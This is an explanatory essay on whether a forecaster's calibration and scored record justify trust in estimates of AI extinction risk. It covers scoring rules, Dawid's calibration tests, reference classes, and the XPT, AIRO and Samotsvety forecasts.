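# Does a good forecasting record justify trust in an estimate of AI extinction risk?

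## The argument from a forecaster's record

Researchers, forecasters and bloggers publish widely differing estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, often called P(doom). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, in a post that prompted Gold's *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a sceptical essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, notes that the blogger Scott Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three. Superforecasters, generalists chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, give much lower estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, their median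 for human extinction by 2100 from all causes was 1%, according to the organisers' post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Nobody can check an estimate of AI extinction risk by waiting to see what happens, so people who have to choose among estimates often look at the forecasters' records instead. Someone who has been right about many other things seems to deserve to be taken seriously on this one.

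A case from 2026 includes both a forecasting record and a risk estimate. In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which four leading language models forecast catastrophes. The question nearest to extinction is whether AI will be the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' median answer was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Extinction would also kill at least 10% of the population, so a forecaster who gives 12.3% for 2100 cannot consistently give AI extinction by then a higher probability. Alexander gave 20% for the same date in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). The models' 6% by 2050 is also lower than Hubinger's figure for the next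 ten years alone.

The institute's case for trusting the models begins with their forecasting record. The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that tracks how well language models forecast real-world events (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on this benchmark. The institute takes this as some basis for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available.

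The economist Tim Harford discussed AIRO in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) and was not very persuaded by it. He recalled that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the research on superforecasters, dealt with vague pundits by tying each prediction to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford wrote that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

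### Scoring a record

A scored record is a list of a forecaster's past forecasts on resolved questions, with their grades. Each forecast must be on a resolvable question, meaning one whose answer people will know and agree on by a stated date, such as "Will the Democrats win the next election?" rather than "Will AI go badly?"

Defenders of a forecasting record usually cite its calibration, the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen over a set of forecasts. The statistician Philip Dawid gave the standard illustration in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982): of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30%, about 30% should happen in the long run. Here is a made-up record of 100 forecasts.

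| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The forecasts closely match the outcomes. A perfect match would have been four events in the 10% group and twelve in the 60% group, but a difference of one could easily be luck. This forecaster is calibrated, as far as 100 forecasts can show. The table has no row for probabilities below about 1%, where many extinction estimates lie.

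Calibration alone takes little skill. Dawid pointed out that a weather forecaster would be calibrated if he gave the long-run frequency of rain as his forecast every day. In the table, 34 of the 100 events happened, so another forecaster who answered "34%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but would lack discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not.

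Forecasters grade both qualities at once with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and a known outcome into a number. Two rules are common, and in the versions below a lower score is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

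If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the logarithmic score is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.3² = 0.09 and −ln 0.7, about 0.36. Over all 100 questions, the forecaster in the table has an average Brier score of 0.166 and the rival has 0.224. The rival is perfectly calibrated but scores worse because the rival's forecasts discriminate less well between events that happen and events that don't.

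Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief. Under the Brier score, if she believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules treat probabilities near zero very differently. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and almost exactly 1, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8. A forecaster who had said 0% would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty.

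### When a question cannot yield a score

A forecast can't be scored without a known outcome. For a question about AI and extinction, there can be no known outcome to score against because the date is too distant, people dispute the question's wording, or nobody would be left to record a "yes".

The long wait for an outcome is the least serious of these problems, because it eventually ends. Someone alive in 2101 could grade AIRO's forecast of a catastrophe by 2100, but that would be far too late for anyone deciding now how much to spend on safety research or whether to pass a law. The forecast for 2030 will resolve within about four years, though observers would learn very little about the forecaster from a single "no" after a forecast of 0.47%.

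A badly worded forecasting question can leave people unable to agree on what happened when the date arrives, or can let them agree only because it has been narrowed. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a case of the second kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The forecasting site Metaculus had asked whether "human-machine intelligence parity" would arrive before 2040, and the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people was 96%. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96% on that definition but thought the definition too watered down to matter much for policy. AIRO's phrase "proximate cause" could create the first problem, because people could disagree about whether AI was the proximate cause of an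 epidemic or a war to which both people and AI systems contributed.

Extinction adds a difficulty that neither waiting longer nor wording the question carefully can remove, because only a "no" can ever be recorded. Suppose one forecaster gives AI extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores in 2101 will be 0.0001 and 0.04, and the lower estimate will win. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compute the scores. The lower estimate therefore wins whenever there are scores to compare, so the scores cannot show which forecaster judged the danger better, and in this sense the estimates are unscorable. AIRO's headline question avoids this particular problem, since a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people able to record it.

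### The demand for a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor open their essay for policymakers by imagining that they announce an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would take the number seriously without asking for evidence. They argue that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". A government that restricts what people may do based on a probability has to be able to explain that probability to them.

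They see three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. An insurer can argue by induction from the past accidents of similar drivers. An astronomer can argue partly by deduction. Thousands of small asteroid impacts have left evidence, and a physical model relates an impact's energy to its frequency, so the astronomer can infer the rate of much larger impacts even though nobody has seen one. They think estimates of AI extinction risk have neither kind of support, which leaves the forecaster's own judgment. A forecaster who relies on judgment can still appeal to a good track record, even though the method may be hidden, but they find three barriers to this appeal.

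- **No reference class.** A reference class is the set of cases that we treat as similar enough to the present one for their frequencies to guide us, and AI extinction is so unlike anything people have forecast before that, for Narayanan and Kapoor, skill elsewhere is no evidence of skill here, just as a fine record on elections would not make an alien landing more believable.
- **Low base rate.** Very rare events hardly ever turn up in a record, so someone who overstates their probability many times over can still score well, a point the essay supports with a thought experiment about two forecasters.
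- **Long horizon.** The answers come too late to grade anyone, and for extinction they do not come at all.

They allow that reciprocal scoring may partly overcome the last barrier, the wait for an outcome, but add that it does not address the missing reference class or the rarity of the event. Under reciprocal scoring, organisers grade forecasters on how well they predict the forecasts of another skilled group, so they can grade them before the outcome is known.

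Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, makes the same demand more bluntly. He writes that a percentage from a senior safety researcher sounds to most people like an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrow claim. They do not object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, and they accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private decision-makers. They also accept arguments from a forecaster's record when the questions are similar. For example, they say that someone who has been good at predicting when AI will reach various milestones has given us evidence that they will predict such milestones well in future.

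They focus their scrutiny on high estimates, arguing that advocates of restrictive policy rely on those and so carry the burden of proof. But when they compare the XPT's two groups, whose median estimates for AI extinction by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, they write that whatever weight the numbers deserve should go to the superforecasters, because trained generalists have outpredicted domain experts in past research. This argument uses past performance to favour the smaller number, though they hedge it heavily and suspect that even 0.38% may be far too high. The same standard should apply to anyone who cites a forecasting record, whether in support of a 20% estimate or a 0.38% one.

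### The reply, premise by premise

Defenders of the record can grant most of this. Human extinction will happen at most once, so there is no frequency of AI extinctions to consult. But the forecaster has said "30%" many times, about many different things, and anyone can count how often those things happened.

Dawid's account of calibration supports this argument to some extent. He wrote that calibration resembles the definition of probability as a frequency but doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions. The thirty forecasts in the 30% row of the table could concern subjects as different as a by-election, a merger and the rainfall in Denver. They are grouped together because the same person made them and gave each the same probability. Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in a similar way, citing the forecasting team Samotsvety, whose 17% forecasts, he says, come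 true about 17% of the time.

Set out in steps, the inference from the record to the estimate is this:

1. The forecaster's scored record is calibrated.
2. The new estimate comes from the same process of judgment that produced the record.
3. That process works as well on this kind of question as on the questions in the record.
4. So the estimate deserves trust.

Premise 1 can mostly be checked by counting outcomes when the probabilities are in the middle of the scale. Near zero, this takes far more questions. If each event had a 0.47% chance, AIRO's figure for 2030, one would need more than 2,000 resolved questions to expect ten of the events to happen. The lazy rival with his 34% also shows that one may learn little about a single forecast from a property of the whole set. *What calibration says about a single forecast* discusses that problem, and *Records and very small probabilities* tests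 premise 1 at the low end of the scale.

Premise 2 can fail without anyone noticing. A person may research an election for a week but give a P(doom) on the spot when an interviewer asks. For AIRO, the premise depends on which systems earned the record and which produced the estimate. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the AI forecasters now level with the best humans are usually specialised systems from forecasting startups, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. The institute fills AIRO's ensemble with general-purpose models, which it picks by their score on an index of overall capability. *The forecaster's past judgments as a reference class* tests whether judgments from the record and the new estimate belong in one set.

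Premise 3 is about transfer, which means that calibration or accuracy shown on one kind of question holds on another. Most of the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is about this premise. The XPT's organisers described superforecasters as having a record of accuracy "over short time horizons", but 2100 is decades away. Transfer can also fail between questions that seem much more alike than one about an election and one about extinction. Alexander mentions a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier, in which AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one party wins, how likely is a market crash?) than on ordinary ones. He treats how much accuracy is lost between types of question as something researchers still have to measure, and he calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail. *Evidence on short-run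 accuracy and views of extinction risk* tests premise 3 against the tournament results, and *Records and very small probabilities* tests it for rare events.

The conclusion, step 4, does not specify how much to trust an estimate or for what purpose. An estimate good enough for a friendly bet may be a poor guide to a law that delays a technology, or to a decision that risks everyone's life. *Calibration and decisions when one outcome outweighs the rest* examines whether the conclusion holds for such decisions. *Checks on a forecast that do not need its outcome* covers support for an estimate from outside the record, and *How far a scored record supports an extinction estimate* assesses the whole inference. Readers must also decide which estimate to trust, because the forecasters on AIRO disagree. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, while a panel of human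 experts gave 2% on a similar question a few months earlier.

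## What calibration says about a single forecast

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, whereas an estimate of extinction risk is a single forecast. One can learn little about a single forecast from the calibration of the set it belongs to, as a worked example shows.

Suppose a forecaster has answered 1,000 resolvable questions with probabilities that average about 30%. If she is calibrated, about 300 of the events will happen. Now suppose she had answered one question with 12% instead of 0.4%. The XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 is close to 0.4%, and the AIRO models' median for an AI catastrophe by the same year is close to 12%, so the change is about as large as a serious disagreement over AI risk. It raises the expected number of events by 0.12 − 0.004 = 0.116.

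Chance alone moves the count far more. If the events are independent and each has a 30% chance, the standard deviation of the count is √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14. A calibrated forecaster could easily see 290 events or 312, so nobody could detect a shift of 0.116. Sorting the forecasts into groups helps only a little. Among 100 events with a 10% chance each, the standard deviation is still 3, and one event can change the count by at most one. A scoring rule is no more sensitive. If the event doesn't happen, switching from 0.4% to 12% worsens her average Brier score by about 0.000014.

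So nobody could tell from the record whether 0.4% or 12% was the better answer to that question. The record would be even less useful for judging an estimate that can't be scored, because that estimate, unlike the disputed question here, would never be included in it.

Mistakes show up in a forecaster's record when she repeats them. If she had said 12% on fifty questions where 0.4% was right, she would have expected six events and probably seen none. A good record is therefore evidence that she has no bad habits of this kind. It supports a new estimate to the extent that the estimate comes from the habits behind her record, but it can't rule out a mistake she makes only once.

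### Dawid's four tests

Some tests of a forecasting record are stricter than counting events. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) asks what people can mean by the risk of a single event, such as one prisoner's reoffending, and describes four increasingly strict kinds of calibration. He uses examples about rain. In one, it rains every other day. One forecaster says 50% every day. Another has a crystal ball and says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one.

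| Test | Where average forecast and frequency must match | Always 50% | Crystal ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration | All days together | Passes | Passes |
| Probability calibration | All days with the same stated probability | Passes | Passes |
| Subset calibration | Any set of days chosen without looking at the weather, such as every second day | Fails | Passes |
| Information-based calibration | Any set of days chosen using only what the forecaster knew at the time | Fails | Passes |

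The man who always says 50% passes the two easier tests because it rains on half of all days. He fails subset calibration because it rains on every odd-numbered day, and he still says 50% on those days.

To see why Dawid wanted a fourth test, suppose instead that tomorrow's weather is the same as today's nine times out of ten. In the long run it rains on half of all days and half of odd-numbered days, so a forecaster who always says 50% passes subset calibration. But he is miscalibrated on days that follow a wet day, when it rains 90% of the time. He knew it had rained the day before and didn't use that information. Dawid's own example of such a test is to check only the Tuesdays that followed two wet days.

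When people cite calibration in arguments about AI risk, as Alexander did for Samotsvety, they usually mean probability calibration. A forecaster can be well calibrated in this sense because her errors cancel out. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to each of fifty political events and fifty technological ones, and ten of the political events and twenty of the technological ones happen. Thirty of the hundred events happened, which matches her forecasts, but she was too high on politics and too low on technology. Anyone relying on her technology forecasts would need to see her results for each field separately.

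Dawid proved that if two forecasters work from the same information and both pass the strictest test, the difference between their probabilities shrinks to zero as the sequence of events goes on. He calls this asymptotic identification. Suppose that one forecaster's probability of rain stayed ten percentage points above the other's on an endless series of days. A tester with the same information could pick out those days in advance. The proportion of them with rain couldn't match both forecasts, so at least one forecaster would fail.

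This comes close to what a defender of the record needs, because frequencies in groups seem to determine the probabilities of individual events. But Dawid notes that one could change the probabilities of finitely many events and the forecaster would still pass. Changing one forecast out of *N* moves the average by at most 1/*N*, which becomes negligible as *N* grows, just as 0.116 of an event was negligible among 1,000 forecasts. A forecaster who passes the strictest test could replace her extinction estimate with 0.4%, 12% or 99% and still pass.

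The result also applies only to forecasters with the same information. Suppose Anna knows only whether it rained on earlier days, while Ben also knows the temperature and wind speed. Each can pass the tests suited to what they know. On the days when Anna says 40%, Ben's probabilities will vary but average 40%. They may disagree every day without either making a mistake. A safety researcher inside an AI company and a superforecaster outside it also have different information, so they could disagree about extinction even if both had flawless records.

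Dawid imagines having to state the risk that Cain, a prisoner up for parole, will commit a violent act, and he asks why anyone else should care about his personal probability. He answers that if his earlier forecasts have passed a suitable set of tests, others may have "some limited confidence" in this one. He presents this step as an informal analogy with the limit theorem, and he requires enough relevant data to carry out the tests. For Cain, a tester could look at forecasts about other released prisoners. Which forecasts a tester could use for an extinction estimate depends on the choice of reference class.

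### Why forecasters expect to be calibrated

A forecaster's confidence in her own calibration is little help to anyone else, for a reason Dawid proved in 1982. His theorem is about coherent forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. This means nobody can combine bets such a forecaster considers fair into a package certain to lose her money.

Each day the forecaster gives a probability for an event on the next day, using everything she has learned so far. A tester selects some of the days by any rule he likes, deciding on each day before its outcome is known. After *k* days, let *p*ₖ be the proportion of the selected days on which the event happened, and let πₖ be her average probability for those days. Dawid proved that, according to the forecaster's own probabilities, the difference *p*ₖ − πₖ is certain to shrink to zero as long as the number of selected days keeps growing.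 She expects the gap between each outcome and her forecast to be zero on average, like the winnings from one round of a fair game, so she expects the gaps to average out over a long enough run.

Suppose that every day a forecaster states a median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, and over many days 80% of the temperatures turn out to be above her median. By her own probabilities, each day's temperature had an independent 50% chance of being above the median, so she has to regard this record as virtually impossible even while she is looking at it.

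Dawid thought this was a serious problem for the theory of coherence. Forecasters are rarely well calibrated in practice, and no realistic forecaster would be certain that she was. He suggested that a forecaster should treat her own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, and modify or replace them if they fit events badly. He admitted that this would be incoherent. The statistician Joseph Kadane was less worried. In a comment on the paper, he pointed out that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will probably be wrong within a week.

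The same goes for people with opposite views of AI. A forecaster who says 12% and one who says 0.4% can both be coherent, and if they are, each is certain of being calibrated in the long run.

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used this to argue against calibration as a standard. If every coherent forecaster is almost sure that she will be calibrated in the long run, long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. He also objected to short-run calibration as a standard, because forecasters can improve their expected calibration by misreporting their beliefs.

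Calibration on its own is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster can sometimes improve her expected score by reporting probabilities she doesn't believe. For example, a forecaster thinks that one event has a 90% chance and that another, independent event has a 10% chance. We measure her calibration by the average squared distance between her stated probabilities and the frequencies in each group of equal forecasts, so zero is perfect. If she reports 90% and 10%, each group contains one event, and her expected score is 0.09. If she reports 50% for both, both events are in one group. There is an 82% chance that exactly one of them happens, which would give her a perfect score, and an 18% chance that both or neither happen, which would give her 0.25. Her expected score is therefore 0.045, half of what she would get by reporting her real beliefs. Under the Brier score, the same change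 would worsen her expected score from 0.09 to 0.25.

The statistician Frank Lad objected even more directly in *The calibration question* (1984), arguing that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any one event. He held that calibration is a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and that every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated under his proposed definition. He added that someone with a bad record could reasonably put part of it down to luck, but would have to weigh that against the possibility that she hadn't known enough.

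Lad is right that no frequency fixes the probability of a particular event, as Dawid's caveat about finitely many forecasts confirms. But Lad's argument is a less convincing reason to ignore records. If someone has said 90% several hundred times and been right half the time, other people have good reason to discount her next 90%, whatever she thinks of her luck. Dawid likewise treats calibration as a minimal check, which can discredit a forecaster who fails it but cannot establish that one who passes is doing everything right.

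### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game between a forecaster and Nature, which chooses the sequence of events. A forecaster who isn't allowed to randomise loses, because an opponent who can work out her forecasts could make it rain exactly when she says less than 50%. If she can choose her forecasts partly at random, she can win by using a procedure that brings her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence Nature has chosen.

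Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof. Suppose a "rainmaker" controls the weather. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, she could easily be calibrated by announcing each day's true chance of rain, rounded to a convenient value. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could use. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if a player in a finite game where players may randomise has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, she also has a single strategy that does as well against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing the rainmaker's plans or any meteorology.

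Hart also shows that after *N*³ forecasts, the forecaster can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/*N*, where the error is the average distance between forecasts and frequencies. With *N* = 10, the expected error is at most ten percentage points after 1,000 forecasts. Foster and Vohra wrote up their result in 1991 and published it in 1998. Hart says they received many rejections from editors who said it could not be true.

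Good calibration therefore doesn't prove knowledge. But that doesn't mean calibrated human forecasters are merely doing what the procedure does. A person using it would have to follow its instructions and, as Foster and Hart point out in *Calibeating* (2022), ignore whatever she knew about the subject. The guarantee is also too loose to explain a very close match over a few hundred questions, since by Hart's formula, guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would take a million forecasts. Still, a match that close may require little knowledge when nobody is trying to trick the forecaster, as the rival who answered "34%" to every question showed.

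A more important difference is that tournament organisers also grade human forecasters on discrimination. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score used in the example with two events and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group of equal forecasts. A forecaster with good discrimination has a low refinement score. In the previous section's made-up record of 100 forecasts, the forecaster's Brier score of 0.166 consists of less than 0.001 for calibration and about 0.165 for refinement. The rival's 0.224 is all refinement, so almost all of the difference between their scores comes from discrimination.

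Foster and Hart argue that people should test experts by the Brier score for this reason. They give the example of a forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry day. She is badly calibrated, but she has sorted the days perfectly, and anyone who noticed could read her 75% as 100% and her 25% as 0%. They prove that such corrections work even while the forecasts are still coming in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she gave that forecast. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can therefore fix a forecaster's calibration, but not her ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

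Calibration still has practical value. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that a forecaster who is calibrated by the usual squared measure is also calibrated by every other proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, which excludes the logarithmic rule. They apply this to someone who always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right. If the forecasts are calibrated, she could not have done noticeably better on average by choosing some other action every time the forecast was 30%, or every time it was 60%. This holds whatever she wants, provided that her gains and losses are bounded. But it applies only to her average over a long sequence of decisions, and she could still lose badly on any one of them.

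A good Brier score is good evidence that a forecaster knows something about the questions in her record. It does not make the record more informative about one further forecast, because the Brier score is also an average. In the example of 1,000 forecasts, even if the event happened, which is the worst outcome for the lower estimate, saying 0.4% instead of 12% would have worsened her average score by only about 0.0002.

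### Reconciling two forecasters

Comparing two forecasters who disagree can teach us more than testing each alone. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes a 2003 result by Alvaro Sandroni that extends the problem with calibration to other tests. If a test of a single forecaster is guaranteed to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, then someone who doesn't know them can also pass it, on any sequence of events. Tests that compare two forecasters can avoid this problem, because if one gives many events a 12% chance and the other gives the same events 0.4%, they can't both be right.

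Roth and colleagues turn this into a method for settling disagreements. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast which small banks will fail within a year, and for each of 200 banks Anna gives a 12% chance and Ben gives 0.4%. Anna expects 24 of these banks to fail and Ben expects about one. If ten fail, the frequency is 5%, and both were wrong. Anna was further off, so the method first lowers her forecasts for these banks by seven points. If the remaining gap still matters, it then raises Ben's to 5%. The process is repeated with another large group on which they differ.

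Roth and colleagues show that this must end in near agreement. Let α be the share of cases on which two forecasters differ by more than a small amount ε.

1. One of the forecasters is higher than the other in at least half of these cases, and those cases make up at least α/2 of the total.
2. Within that group, their average forecasts are more than ε apart, so at least one average is ε/2 or more away from the actual frequency.
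3. Correcting that forecaster's average lowers her expected Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

Each correction makes the forecasts more accurate, so neither forecaster can reasonably refuse it. Since a Brier score can't go below zero, the corrections must stop after a limited number of rounds, and they stop only when large disagreements have become rare.

The method leads to agreement, but not always on the truth. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God decided at random, before time began, which days would be wet. Nobody could tell these worlds apart by looking at the weather, although in the second the probability of rain on each day is really 0% or 100%.

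They also discuss a difficulty that applies directly to extinction. Suppose two models have gone through the process and agree to within one percentage point on 99% of people, but Kasey is in the remaining 1%. Kasey wants to know his own risk, and the models' agreement about other people doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues admit that they "can say nothing about Kasey's true individual probability". They can promise only that few people are in his position. This makes it practical for institutions to treat these people differently, for instance by referring them to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is more favourable to them.

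The extinction question has no equivalent of the 200 banks. Anna and Ben may disagree by a factor of thirty, but the method compares estimates with a frequency, which in a group of one can only be 0% or 100%. Even if humanity survived to 2100 and someone counted that as a result, survival would be only 1.13 times as probable on an estimate of 0.4% as on an estimate of 12% (0.996 divided by 0.88), which would hardly settle the disagreement. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to record the result.

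They could try the method on other questions they disagree about, such as when AI systems will reach particular milestones. This would show which of them forecasts milestones better and might change one of their minds about AI in general. The result would bear on extinction only if they made the same kind of error about extinction as about milestones. They could also compare how they revise their estimates over time, as *Checks on a forecast that do not need its outcome* discusses.

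### The comparison with insurance and medicine

Defenders of the record can object that this reasoning would also rule out sensible uses of group statistics for individuals. Each person dies only once, yet life insurers set prices from the death rates of groups, and doctors tell patients about risks measured in other people. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that she had undergone a preventive double mastectomy because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid believes that the number came from a genetic testing company, which said that people with a mutation in BRCA1 or BRCA2 have a risk of up to 87% by the age of 70. Jolie used a frequency among carriers to make an irreversible decision about her own case, and few people would say that she should have ignored it.

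This objection is correct but limited. Nobody can check the probability of any single event, and rejecting all such probabilities would rule out most medical advice. The extinction estimate is therefore not defective merely because it concerns something that can happen only once.

Using a group's frequency as the probability for one member requires an assumption, and Dawid describes two versions of it. Someone who thinks of probabilities as frequencies has to assume that the members are identical in all relevant characteristics, which is rarely true of people. Someone who thinks of probabilities as degrees of belief needs only a weaker assumption, called exchangeability: she has no information that would lead her to treat one member differently from another, so shuffling their names would not change any of her probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that if she regards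 an unlimited sequence of cases as exchangeable, she must believe that the frequency will settle at some value. If she then learned that value and nothing else, it would be her probability for each case.

Exchangeability depends on what a person knows, so learning more can remove it. Dawid gives the example of a large group of students taking an exam. A teacher who knows that they differ in ability, but not which ones are able, can treat them as exchangeable and use the overall failure rate as the probability that a student named Karl will fail. Once she finds out that Karl is exceptionally bright, that rate is no longer the right probability for him, though it is still correct for the group.

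An insurer can rely on a rough version of the assumption because it covers thousands of people and stays in business if its average is right. A patient has only her own case, so she depends much more on being similar to the people in the study. She can at least ask whether they had the same mutation and were about the same age, and researchers know what happened to them.

In a forecasting record, the group consists of the forecaster's past forecasts. If a forecaster has often said 12%, and about 12% of those events have happened, using 12% for human extinction requires treating the extinction forecast as exchangeable with the others. That would be reasonable for someone who knew only that the forecaster said 12% about something. Someone who knows that the forecast is about human extinction has more information, as the teacher did about Karl, and has to decide whether it is a reason to expect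 a different error from that in the past forecasts.

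## The forecaster's past judgments as a reference class

People who defend relying on a forecaster's record think that who made a forecast matters more than its subject. For them, the right reference class for an extinction estimate is the forecaster's own past judgments, whatever they were about. Scott Alexander argues in detail for something close to this view in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

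Alexander imagines a client asking the forecasting team Samotsvety whether Joe Biden will be impeached. The team answers 17%, and Alexander gives several reasons why this is a better answer than 38% or 99.9999%. Events to which Samotsvety gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Prediction markets, experts and other superforecasters would arrive at a similar number on their own. The number rises or falls as news makes impeachment more or less likely. Samotsvety's numbers are also useful, since an oil company that based its decisions on them would do better than one that used random numbers between 1 and 100.

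Alexander concludes that a number with all these properties is the chance of impeachment. He says that anyone with a metaphysical objection to calling it a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. He estimates a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

The argument works well for impeachment, because an oil trader can profit from the 17% without a theory of probability. But Alexander then moves from a team's political forecast to his own forecast about AI, and Samotsvety's results don't show that his 20% is reliable. He also concedes that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about impeachment or a Mars landing, which are in turn more lightly held than a weather forecast. He still thinks a probability is the clearest way to state such an opinion, because it doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. Someone can give heads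 a 50% chance both for a fair coin and for one she suspects is biased in an unknown direction. He says that anyone who wants to know how much thought went into a number can ask.

This is a good defence of stating a number. But someone deciding whether to adopt another person's number needs the information it leaves out, and has to get that information from the forecaster's record.

Defenders have a stronger case when the record includes forecasts about AI. If someone is repeatedly surprised by what AI systems can do, we have a reason to doubt their assurances that the technology will stay harmless. Someone who has been right about several years of progress probably understands some of what drives it. Defenders can add that many serious risks lack an obvious reference class. Governments have to judge how likely a nuclear escalation is without a long list of past cases, and it seems sensible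 for them to listen to people who have judged other things well.

### Samotsvety's record and its AI forecasts

Samotsvety has published both a record and estimates of AI risk, so readers can see how well Alexander's description fits.

Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists results from several forecasting sites. On INFER, formerly called CSET-Foretell, the team came first in 2020 with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up (lower is better). It came first again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the site's professional forecasters. Twelve members also report their Brier scores on another site, Good Judgment Open, and all twelve beat the median listed for comparison, by 18% to 37%.

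These are excellent results. Samotsvety's home page quotes Alexander as saying that, if tournaments exist to show whom we can trust, "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'". But the list gives only ranks and average scores, not how often the team's 17% forecasts came true. A forecaster who is good at telling likely events from unlikely ones can have a low Brier score and still be somewhat miscalibrated. The closest thing to a breakdown by subject is a list of members' places in competitions on single topics, such as Covid-19 or the 2020 US election.

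Samotsvety (2022) also published eleven members' forecasts about AI. For each question, the team dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. It gave a separate figure for five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining Samotsvety. The team did this to reduce concerns about in-group bias, because many people in that movement worry about AI risk.

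| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI arrives within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |

AGI here means AI that would transform the economy as much as a cheap substitute for all human labour would. The takeover question assumes that no other catastrophe comes first. A takeover or an existential catastrophe could leave survivors, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk.

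Alexander expected good forecasters to arrive at similar numbers independently. But members of Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team, gave estimates of AI takeover ranging from 3% to 91.5%, even though most of them had read the same report and the team had discussed the subject over several weekly meetings. Superforecasters in the XPT gave a median estimate of 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100. Extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, and several Samotsvety members are also superforecasters. So a reader who trusts forecasters with outstanding records still has to choose among very different numbers.

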